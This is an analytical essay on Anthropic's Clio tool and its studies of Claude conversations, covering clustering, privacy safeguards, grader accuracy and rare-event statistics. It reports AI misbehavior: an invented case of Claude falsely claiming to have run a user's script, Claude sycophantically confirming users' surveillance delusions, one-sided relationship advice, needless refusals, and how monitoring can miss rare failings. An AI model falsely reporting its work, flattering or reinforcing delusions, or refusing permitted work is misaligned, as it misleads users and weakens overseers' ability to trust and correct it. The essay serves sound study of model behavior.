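# Anthropic's privacy-preserving studies of Claude conversations as evidence about model behavior

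## Clio, December 2024: how conversations become statistics

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, uses a tool called Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to study how people use Claude without its researchers reading the conversations. Claude reads them instead, in samples of up to a few million, and groups similar ones together. The researchers see only a title, a short description and a size for each group. Anthropic published the method in December 2024, has since based a series of studies on it, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

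Clio helps developers study real conversations with a model, which are hard to review directly. Developers learn much of what they know about a model from test scenarios that researchers invent. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio*, the paper that introduced the system, these tests can only find problems that somebody thought to look for. Production traffic, meaning the conversations users have with a released model, shows what happens in actual use. But users include medical worries and company secrets, some of the content would distress a human reviewer, and no team could read more than a small fraction of the millions of messages sent each day. Companies also have a commercial reason not to disclose what their customers do.

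That traffic can include both misuse, where a user seeks something prohibited, such as spam, and misbehavior, where the model acts badly regardless of what the user wanted. Much of what follows depends on this distinction.

An invented case shows the difference between misuse by a user and misbehavior by the model. Ines runs a bakery called Golden Crust in a village of 900 people. She pastes in a Python script that adds up her weekly orders and asks why it crashes. Claude corrects one line and tells her that it has run the script and the totals now come out right, but it never ran the script. This false assurance is a small, ordinary kind of misbehavior, and there is no misuse because Ines did nothing wrong.

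### From a conversation to a cluster

To survey general use, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a random sample of one million conversations, drawn from the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai over eight days in October 2024. For some other analyses, they sampled Claude's individual replies and then kept one per conversation, so long conversations were more likely to be included than short ones.

Clio next extracts facets, which are questions or attributes it applies to every conversation in the sample. Simple code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For facets that require reading the conversation, Clio gives a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) the transcript and a question. In the survey of general use, the question was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" Haiku must answer in at most two sentences, without using proper nouns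 or assuming good or bad faith. For Ines's conversation, the answer might be "to fix an error in a script that totals a small bakery's orders."

The summary leaves out the names of the bakery and the village, as well as Claude's false assurance. Clio worked as intended in omitting the assurance, since the question was about the task. A facet asking whether the assistant claimed to have done something it had not done could have preserved it, but somebody would have had to think of that question first. Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as a "bottom-up" method for finding what nobody anticipated, which is fair within a facet, but people still choose the facets from the top down.

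The third step turns each answer into a point in space. A standard language tool, a sentence embedding model, converts the sentence into a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio then runs k-means, an old and simple clustering algorithm. It places k centers among the points, assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. What it tries to make small is the total squared distance

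Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²,

where xᵢ is the point for conversation i and μ₍c(i)₎ is the center of the cluster it belongs to. Every conversation ends up somewhere, however odd it is. Tamkin and colleagues are candid that conversation types shade into one another and do not fall into natural clumps, so a cluster is better thought of as a neighborhood than as a species. They used thousands of clusters in practice but withhold the exact k, because it would tell abusers how much coordinated activity could pass without forming a cluster of its own.

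A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside it, and writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words that should fit most of the conversations in the cluster. Ines's conversation might now be in a cluster titled "Debug scripts for small business record-keeping", along with several hundred others.

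Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Claude repeatedly groups the clusters into broader ones until a few dozen or fewer remain at the top. The target ratio between the sizes of successive levels is constant. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the levels have 1,000, 100 and 10 clusters. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree and can color it by other facets, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for extracting the facets.

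### Four layers of privacy

Tamkin and colleagues count as private any information that could identify a person, or even a 15-person business or a 100-person village. They use four safeguards to protect Ines's private information from analysts.

1. The model that summarizes her conversation has instructions to leave private details out.
2. Clio discards any cluster that falls below a minimum number of accounts and a minimum number of conversations, the aggregation threshold. If only Ines and two neighbors ever asked about bakery scripts, nobody would see that cluster.
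3. The model that writes the cluster's title and description gets the same instruction about private details.
4. A last model audits the finished descriptions on a five-point scale and removes those that are still too specific.

The paper gives no number for the threshold. In *Clio*, a blog post from the day of the release, Simon Willison (2024) reported a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's cost estimate, which assumes clusters of about 100 conversations, though the estimate is for a small run and may not reflect actual practice.

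Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests of Clio's privacy protections, which carry no mathematical guarantee. The best-known guarantee of this kind, differential privacy, puts a provable limit on how much any one person's data can change the output. The researchers judged it difficult to apply to a system that writes free text.

### What the validation covered

For the main accuracy test, the team needed conversations whose topics they already knew, so they had Claude write them. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning or theological questions. Claude divided each into narrower topics, wrote user prompts in 15 languages, and continued each conversation as if answering a real user. Clio summarized and clustered the resulting 19,476 transcripts without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. Clio put 94% of transcripts in the right category, against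 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

On a second set of 19,488 transcripts about topics such as illegal drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84% across 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which they think also made the transcripts worse, and partly to overlap between the categories. Both explanations are plausible, but the tool still did worse on the material that matters most for safety.

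Reviewers also read 200 real conversations, half of them random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries were usually of long conversations with several topics. They left out some topics and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

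The 94% is a respectable figure for how well Clio recovers the topic of a request, which is all the test measured. Each synthetic transcript had one clearly stated topic, while real conversations often move between topics. The test categories were also similar in size, with roughly a thousand examples each, whereas the interesting categories in real data may have only three. Claude both wrote and read the transcripts, so the test could not reveal errors that come from a weakness shared by writer and reader. The test did not cover the assistant's side of the conversation, so we cannot infer from it how often, if ever, Claude would notice the false assurance to Ines.

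To test privacy, the team had an auditing model check 5,000 real conversations for private information at successive stages of the pipeline. The auditor found it in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the finished cluster descriptions. The auditor had scored 98% on 1,237 examples, half of which the team had made "private" by inserting fictional details into clean cluster descriptions. This is decent evidence about accidental leaks from ordinary users, but the test didn't include anyone trying to extract information.

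### Safety runs, and what they found

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with different privacy protections. For this work, the safety team drops the aggregation thresholds and cluster auditing and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorized staff may see those results. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic's help page for users, describes this as "a different version" of the tool. The assurance that no employee sees a raw conversation applies only to the research runs, but most of the safety results in the 2024 paper came from the enforcement runs.

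Clio's best-known result is the discovery of a spam network. The tool showed a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke a rule, but Anthropic investigated, found that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. *Clio* (2024), the blog post that announced the tool, dates this to late September 2024. A second cluster led to accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and a third led to people reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these because the wording varied while the meaning stayed the same.

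The team also ran Clio when they expected surprises. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations that touched on politics or voting, and Clio clustered them. Most of what Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules forbid. In October 2024, when a new version of Claude became able to operate a computer desktop, the team clustered conversations in which it did so. This was perhaps the best early chance to catch the model itself behaving unexpectedly. Tamkin and colleagues report that the runs helped them refine safeguards and act against accounts, but they give no example of Claude going wrong while operating a desktop.

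Claude gave each of 500,000 conversations a "concern score" from 1 to 5, and the team compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers, the automated filters for harmful conversations, had flagged. The correlation was r = 0.71, so the two broadly agreed, but about half of the variation between clusters (0.71² ≈ 0.5) was unexplained. The disagreements were useful for finding classifier errors. The classifiers had flagged requests for help with résumés, programmers' questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players' discussions of how much damage a monster does. They had often missed sexually explicit material when users asked Claude to translate it, and they flagged only 31% of one cluster of "unconstrained" role-play.

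Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth in this comparison because it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of 200 conversations. That is probably good enough for finding weak spots in a filter. But the score rates how concerning the conversation is, without separating the user's behavior from Claude's. A conversation about a crime could get a 5 whether Claude helped or refused. The examples in the score's instructions are threats, illegal activity and thoughts of self-harm, so the false assurance to Ines would most likely get a 1.

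Nearly everything the safety runs found, then, is a finding about users or about the filters that watch them.

### What zero cases would mean

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what a user intends. One of their examples, from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share, illustrates this. Someone pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists marked "(1 Point)", which looks a lot like part of a graded quiz. Clio summarized the conversation as a request to answer questions about colonial history and, at the top level, grouped it under help with academic writing and education.

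Clio does not show what people do after they close the chat. The published results also leave out business customers, including every company that runs Claude inside its own products through Anthropic's API, so they are not evidence of how Claude behaves there. Clio is of little use for studying rare behavior, even when that behavior is very serious, and it cannot prove that something is absent.

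It can still set a limit on how common something is, provided that researchers ask a yes-or-no question of every conversation. Suppose a behavior occurs in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that a random sample of n contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and so p ≈ 3/n for small p.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If none of 300 patients has a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, but is unlikely to be higher. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommend the rule but warn that readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For Clio, zero cases in a million conversations would put the rate below about 3 in a million, if the grader (the model that labels the conversations) never missed a case.

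Graders do miss cases. Veterinary scientists have the same trouble when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease using an imperfect blood test, and Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, set out how to allow for it. If the grader catches only a share s of true cases, each conversation produces a detection with probability s·p, and the limit becomes

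p ≈ 3/(s·n).

With n = 1,000,000 and s = 0.1, the upper bound is 30 in a million. On a service with a million conversations a day, up to 30 people a day could encounter the behavior even though the study accurately reported finding no cases.

The value of s is the weak point. It has to come from a test on that particular behavior, and the 94% figure for topics is no substitute. If Claude consistently misses some failing, perhaps because it mistakes it for good conduct both when writing and when reading, then s is close to zero and the sample sets no limit on how common the failing could be.

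False positives can also make a rare behavior look more common than it is. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false cases in a million conversations, far outnumbering a handful of real ones. Meletis and colleagues explain that veterinarians can usually assume no false positives remain because they retest every animal that tests positive. In a research run of Clio, nobody is allowed to open a flagged conversation to check it.

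If a behavior occurs once in a million conversations, a sample of a million contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If the grader catches one case in ten (s = 0.1), the chance that it marks any is under 10%. Even if it marked one, a single conversation could not pass a threshold that requires several accounts. If the minimum were 100 conversations (a guess, since the real figure is secret), researchers would need a sample of about 100 million to expect that many cases, or about a billion to expect the grader to mark that many at s = 0.1. The largest sample in the 2024 paper was about 2.3 million.

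Those 100 cases would also have to fall in the same cluster. If Clio clustered conversations by task, as in the survey of general use, the false assurances would be scattered among the bakery scripts, legal memos and homework problems. Removing the threshold, as in the safety runs, is only a partial fix, because k-means would still put an isolated conversation into the nearest large cluster, and the model that names the cluster is instructed to describe most of its members, not one or two.

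### Early reception

The first outside accounts described Clio as Anthropic had presented it, as a privacy-friendly way to watch users. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), whose headline is typical, is about telling malicious users from ordinary ones. In *Clio*, the blogger onut (2024) called the tool "Claude's Own Conscience" and quoted a report on the spam network by the technology newsletter Platformer, though that report was about users' conduct rather than Claude's.

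Few people publicly challenged Clio's privacy claims at the time. *Research highlight* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes one writer on the subject who was "mildly surprised" that a company with Anthropic's money and expertise had not used a provably private method. He found the layered design reasonable enough, though, and said nothing until a March 2026 paper demonstrated an attack on it.

Willison's post is the most useful of the early reactions because he drew on a 47-minute interview with the team as well as the paper. He highlighted a remark from the interview about clusters in which Claude refused unusually often. If the team decided that the requests in such a cluster were harmless and Claude was being overcautious, they could hire people to write new training examples on those topics, or generate them, without using the conversations themselves. Needless refusal is a fault in the model, and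 Clio could show it because refusals are common and a facet already recorded them.

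## The 2025 studies: work, values and emotional support

Anthropic added new facets to Clio for its three large studies of 2025. The first examined the work people bring to Claude, the second the values Claude expresses, and the third how people use Claude for emotional support. Only the second study's main question was about Claude itself.

### The Economic Index

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Economic Index in February 2025 to track AI's effects on the labor market, and released the data for others to use (Anthropic, 2025). The Index's first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), analyzed over four million Claude.ai conversations from Free and Pro accounts. Most of its main results come from one million of those conversations, from one week in December 2024.

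Claude 3.5 Haiku first screened each conversation with a yes-or-no question, "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" made this a loose filter. Handa and colleagues examined the conversations that passed and found that 23% were not work and 5–10% were coursework. They kept most of these, reasoning that someone planning their own meals is still doing a dietitian's task.

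Claude then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET has too many tasks to fit in a prompt, so Clio and Claude arranged them in a tree, with 12 groups at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Claude worked down the tree, choosing the best fit at each level. A task counted as "used" if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts matched it. That is far below the 1,000 users per cluster that Willison had reported for Clio, so the threshold evidently varies between studies.

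Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of conversations. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% showed it in three quarters.

Claude also sorted conversations by how the user worked with it. Handa and colleagues count two patterns as automation: handing over a task and taking the result ("directive"), and reporting errors back until the result works ("feedback loop"). They count three as augmentation: refining a piece of work with Claude, learning about a subject, and having Claude check the user's work. The split was 57% augmentation to 43% automation.

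The Index is mainly evidence about how people use Claude, as Ines's conversation about her bakery script shows. Claude would match the conversation to a task like correcting errors in software and call it automation. If the script crashed again and she came back to complain, the label would probably change from "directive" to "feedback loop". Claude's false assurance would therefore appear in the data, if at all, as a fact about how Ines likes to work.

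A few of its measures do describe the model. When Claude listed the occupational skills visible in its own replies, "active listening" ranked second. Handa and colleagues attribute this to Claude's habit of rephrasing what users say and asking clarifying questions.

#### How much did people check?

The first reactions came from economists. Marginal Revolution's *Which economic tasks are performed with AI?* (2025), a post on a popular economics blog, called the paper "very impressive". Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were more critical in *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. They doubted that all the conversations in the Index were economic activity. One of the paper's examples is a user whose game keeps crashing for lack of memory, which the Index classifies as a programmer's task.

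They also objected that people had checked only 150 conversations out of four million. In fact, people checked 150 examples for each of two classifications. These reviewers judged 86% of the matches to individual tasks acceptable, and 90.7% of the labels for working patterns the best available. Fradkin guessed that Anthropic would cite privacy as the reason for checking so few. Privacy is at least part of the reason, since Handa and colleagues could read only conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which they concede are probably not typical, but it doesn't really explain why they stopped at 150.

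A sample of 150 conversations is not so bad for estimating overall accuracy. With 129 classified correctly, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, however many conversations the full study contains. Benzell's stronger point was about rare tasks. If 14% of a million conversations are assigned to the wrong task, there are 140,000 errors, an average of about seven for each of the 19,530 tasks, and a task needs only 15 conversations to count as used. Errors don't spread evenly, so some tasks probably passed the threshold on errors alone. Fradkin wanted to see the results with a threshold of 100 or 1,000.

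Later editions showed another weakness, which is that the choice of grader affects the result. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) reported that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time, with 49% of conversations. The team had also switched the grader from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. When they reran the new data with the old grader, automation was 45%, so the rise was real, but about four points of it came from the switch. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), which used Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, reported that automation had fallen by four points. The effect of changing graders is modest, as Anthropic says, but the reported fall is no bigger than the effect of the previous switch.

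#### Success, as judged by Claude

The January 2026 edition of the Index added the indicator of success that Fradkin had asked for on the podcast. Claude judged whether it had completed the user's task in a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, all from November 2025. Anthropic had added API traffic the previous September, so the Index now covered some business use. Claude gave itself a success rate of 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. Anthropic reports that the Claude.ai rate was 78% for help with everyday life and 61% for software development, and that it fell as tasks became longer.

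Claude can fail honestly, because a task is too hard or the user forgot to attach a file, so the other 33% does not measure misbehavior. An API record is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, which may partly explain the lower rate there. The grader can also count misbehavior as success because it sees only the transcript. In Ines's transcript, Claude reports that the totals now come out right.

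Anthropic compared the Claude.ai graders with a human researcher's ratings on what it describes as a small set of transcripts, again from users who had sent feedback. It calls the graders "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of the measures as exact. The success rates are probably accurate enough to show that Claude does worse on harder tasks, but the 67% figure is only rough.

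The June 2026 edition made two changes of method, one of which was to how conversations are sampled. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, but Anthropic now samples conversations every day, in enough detail to show that recipe requests peak at 6 p.m. The same data could show whether a behavior of Claude's changed on the day a new model was released, though Anthropic used them to study how work varies over time.

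The second change was a survey that linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 sessions each, giving the Index its first evidence from outside the conversations. Some 68% said they learn more with AI, and the people who delegated most said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic accepts that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill. The respondents were also far from typical, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women. The questions covered jobs and expectations, so the survey cannot show whether Claude's work in any given session was sound.

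### Values in the Wild

In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers turned to Claude's side of the conversation in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). They began with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from a week in February, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Haiku rated how much subjective judgment each one required, and the team kept the more subjective 308,210. This step would have excluded Ines's conversation, because the rating instructions list debugging a function as "mostly objective".

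Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or chooses a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and listed the values the assistant expressed or demonstrated, in one to four words each. It looked at which user goals the assistant endorsed, which considerations the assistant introduced, and how the assistant framed or redirected requests. For users, it counted only values they stated outright.

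It takes little for a response to count as expressing a value. In one example from WildChat, a chatbot shortened the product title of a fake cream cake at a user's request, and the grader credited it with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When the team asked only for values the chatbot had stated, the answer was "none".

This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). In the accompanying blog post, *Values in the wild*, Anthropic concludes that Claude broadly lives up to its training ideals of being helpful, honest and harmless. It cites values such as "epistemic humility" as a match for honesty. But almost any list of ideals will have matches among 3,307 labels. Huang and colleagues report that every value in two standard lists of human values also seems to have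 an equivalent among them.

#### Support and resistance

The study also examined how Claude responded to users' values. Claude strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. In 6.6%, it reframed them by acknowledging the user's concern but offering another perspective. It resisted them mildly in 2.4% and strongly in 3.0%. Most of the rest contained no clear values.

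The grader's instructions count any refusal as strong resistance, so the 3.0% is partly a refusal rate, and it depends heavily on what users ask for. A comparison between models shows how much:

| Strong resistance | Main sample (mostly 3.5 Sonnet) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
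| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Overall, Opus looks three times as resistant as the main sample, but it resisted slightly less than that sample in creative writing and software development. Much of the overall gap may therefore come from what people used Opus for, although the Opus sample was small (9,218 conversations).

Claude also repeated the user's own values back in about 20% of supportive exchanges. Anthropic says this is sometimes appropriate and sometimes pure sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise at the expense of frankness), and that the results don't show which.

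#### Dominance and amorality

A few rare values were plainly unwelcome, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Each occurred less than 0.16% of the time, and most occurred about 0.01% of the time, or in roughly 30 conversations in this sample. It is encouraging that Clio found them at all, because this suggests that a question about the model's side of a conversation can reveal quite rare behavior if the threshold is low enough.

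Anthropic considers jailbreaks, in which users get around the model's safeguards with special techniques, the most likely explanation. The paper more cautiously calls them "possible jailbreaks", which the team passed to safety staff. If this explanation is right, these clusters are evidence of misuse and of safeguards that failed to stop it. But a villain's speech in a story might also receive the label "dominance", as might Claude bullying a user unprompted. Only the bullying would be misbehavior in the sense used here, and a value label cannot distinguish it from the other two.

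Huang and colleagues found a version of this problem when they checked the grader. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the grader may list "religious devotion" among Claude's values. They admit that writing something on request is different from holding the view it expresses.

#### From words to conduct

When Claude gives advice, the values it expresses are good evidence of what guides its conduct. If it keeps recommending healthy boundaries to people with relationship troubles, then that is what it does, whatever goes on inside it. Expressed values are much weaker evidence when Claude describes something the transcript doesn't contain. For example, a bakery owner might ask for a marketing plan, and Claude might say it has carefully compared her prices with those of every bakery nearby when it hasn't. A grader could easily label that "thoroughness" and "transparency".

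Huang and colleagues borrow the idea of revealed preference from economics, which infers what people value from what they choose. But Claude, unlike a shopper choosing between goods, gives up nothing by sounding conscientious. Strong resistance might show Claude's "deepest, most immovable values", as the blog post suggests, but it might equally show which refusals Anthropic trained most thoroughly. Huang and colleagues say that conversations alone cannot fully settle what a model's underlying values are.

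Another limitation is that Claude graded its own responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be biased toward finding helpfulness, but add that it may also be better than another grader at identifying the principles behind its own replies. Six human reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations and agreed with the AI values in 79 of them (98.8%). However, the reviewers were shown Claude's answers and reasoning, which makes agreement easier to reach than if they had labeled the conversations independently. The team did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another. A grader from another company would have been a useful check.

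### Emotional support

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, published in June 2025, examines what Anthropic calls affective conversations, in which people seek coaching, counseling, companionship, romantic or sexual roleplay, or advice on relationships. The sample was 4,459,238 Free and Pro conversations from two weeks in April. Haiku removed requests to produce content, such as stories and blog posts, then sorted the rest by type. That left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the sample.

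Those are findings about users, and they seem reasonably solid. Three people labeled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the labelers agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Even a small share of this sample can be many conversations, since 0.5% is about 22,000.

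#### Pushback

The grader marked each conversation yes or no for whether Claude pushed back against, or refused to comply with, something the user requested or said. Claude did so in less than 10% of coaching and counseling conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice.

Human raters agreed with the grader on pushback 89.8% of the time. If pushback occurs in 10% of conversations, a grader that always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time, so the agreement rate alone is weak evidence of how many real cases the grader catches.

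More importantly, nobody measured how often pushback was called for. A pushback rate under 10% would be fine if nearly all users were being sensible, but worrying if a third were talking themselves into something foolish. Anthropic suggests that low resistance lets people discuss sensitive subjects without fear of judgment, but could also accustom them to "endless empathy" that human relationships rarely provide.

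#### Sentiment

The study also found that people sounded slightly more positive at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. In conversations with at least six user messages, Haiku rated the user's first three and last three on a five-point scale from −1 to +1. The most common result was no change, but ratings rose somewhat more often than they fell. Anthropic takes this to suggest that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns.

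That interpretation infers a lot from a small shift. People tend to open with their problem and discuss it more neutrally later. According to a footnote in the study, this alone could produce such a shift. People who felt worse may also have left before their sixth message.

A more serious problem is that the grader is instructed to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed. The instructions give the example "I feel such peace thinking about death", which the grader should rate as positive. This is a defensible way to measure tone, but it would count a user as improving if they grew steadily happier about a terrible idea while Claude encouraged them.

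#### What Anthropic set aside

Anthropic states that it did not examine extreme patterns of use or whether Claude reinforces delusions or conspiracy theories. It also left roleplay out of the later analysis because there was too little of it. These exclusions matter because they cover much of what people fear from emotional conversations with AI. The reassuring averages describe typical use, and the harm may well occur in less typical conversations.

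Anthropic also did not follow individual users over time, so it could not study emotional dependency. The appendix shows that no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, which means that a few heavy users did not drive the results. But Anthropic notes that this low figure doesn't rule out the existence of heavy users. A random sample of conversations includes only a fraction of each person's chats. If it included one conversation in a hundred, someone who had 100 chats with Claude in those two weeks would appear once on average.

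Anthropic named extreme emotional use, sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusional thinking as subjects for later research.

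## Studies of Claude's own failings, 2026

Anthropic's researchers returned to those subjects in January 2026 with a study of "disempowerment", written with colleagues at the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. In April, Anthropic published a study of sycophancy in personal advice.

### Disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because it is rarely possible to tell what someone values from a transcript, the team measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

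The researchers sampled 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Removing the malicious ones keeps much of the misuse out of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining 110,233 conversations as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

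| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | about 1,150 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 |

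Only the first of these definitions is about what Claude does. The other two describe the user, so a high rating can mean that someone relies heavily on Claude even if each of Claude's answers was sound. In one cluster rated moderate for action distortion, users made about 50 requests for complete news articles that they wanted to publish without anyone detecting the AI, and they seem to have got what they asked for.

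Claude's false assurance to Ines might count as "fabricated information", but the first filter would have removed her conversation, as in the values study.

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. The risk was also higher in conversations about personal subjects. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those on health, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

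Claude's own fault is clearest in the clusters on reality distortion. In one cluster, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude answered with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over dozens of exchanges. Sycophantic agreement was the most common mechanism, and Claude rarely invented things outright. Users usually sought these answers, as Anthropic stresses, but Claude still misbehaved by going along with their delusions.

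#### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found no actual distortion of value judgments, but they had no confirmed example to test that grader on, so the result is uninformative.

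The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so. That conclusion depends on the grader raising few false alarms, which they had checked on only a handful of examples.

The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when the transcript showed that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, and these users often expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably.

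This is awkward for developers, who use human preferences in training. The team therefore tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented prompts. Choosing replies by its scores had little effect on the share of disempowering ones, so the model showed little of the users' bias but did not correct the problem.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues decline to attribute the rise to the models, because it took several months and the people who send feedback may have changed.

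### Rare cases and small errors

To validate the graders, one person labeled 50 English conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The labels covered the three distortions and four related factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except "severe". A grader that confused "moderate" with "severe" would also meet it, although the headline rates depend on that boundary.

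The team did not report how often the graders rate a harmless conversation as severe. For rare cases this is the number that matters most, as an invented error rate shows. One in 6,000 of 1.5 million conversations is 250. Suppose the process wrongly flags 1 conversation in 10,000:

1,500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 150 false alarms.

Then 150 of the 250 cases of severe action distortion would be errors, and the 100 real ones would amount to 1 in 15,000 conversations.

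Even a very good grader could produce 150 false alarms. Opus read only the 110,233 conversations that passed the filter, so that would be one false alarm for every 735 conversations. By the rule of three, the team would need about 2,200 harmless conversations without a single false alarm to rule out an error rate that high. They had 50 conversations, and had deliberately included many that looked severe.

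The same 150 errors would make up only 13% of the severe cases of reality distortion, so that figure is more reliable. The first filter also misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full graders judged moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Clustering exposed one kind of false alarm. Opus had flagged 539 conversations because users seemed to treat Claude as an authority over them. In the second most common pattern among these, users instead treated themselves as the authority, demanding that Claude call them "Master".

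Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. "Around one in a thousand" is a reasonable summary for severe reality distortion. The 1 in 6,000 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's April study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), comes closer to measuring misbehavior directly. It began with a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and in about 38,000 of those, users asked what they should do in their own lives.

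Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these conversations for sycophancy by considering whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a more common subject than spirituality and accounted for the most sycophantic conversations, roughly 1,100 of 3,400.

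Asking whether to leave a partner isn't prohibited, so the fault here is Claude's. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. The grader can mark this as a failing without knowing whether the partner was in the wrong, because Claude couldn't have known either. This improves on the 2025 study of emotional support, which counted how often Claude pushed back but not how often it should have.

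Grader error also matters less at these rates. Even one false alarm in every 50 conversations would account for only 2 of the 9 percentage points. The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret. If a user asks what a tarot card means for their career and Claude answers without questioning tarot, some people would call that sycophancy and others would say Claude was just answering the question.

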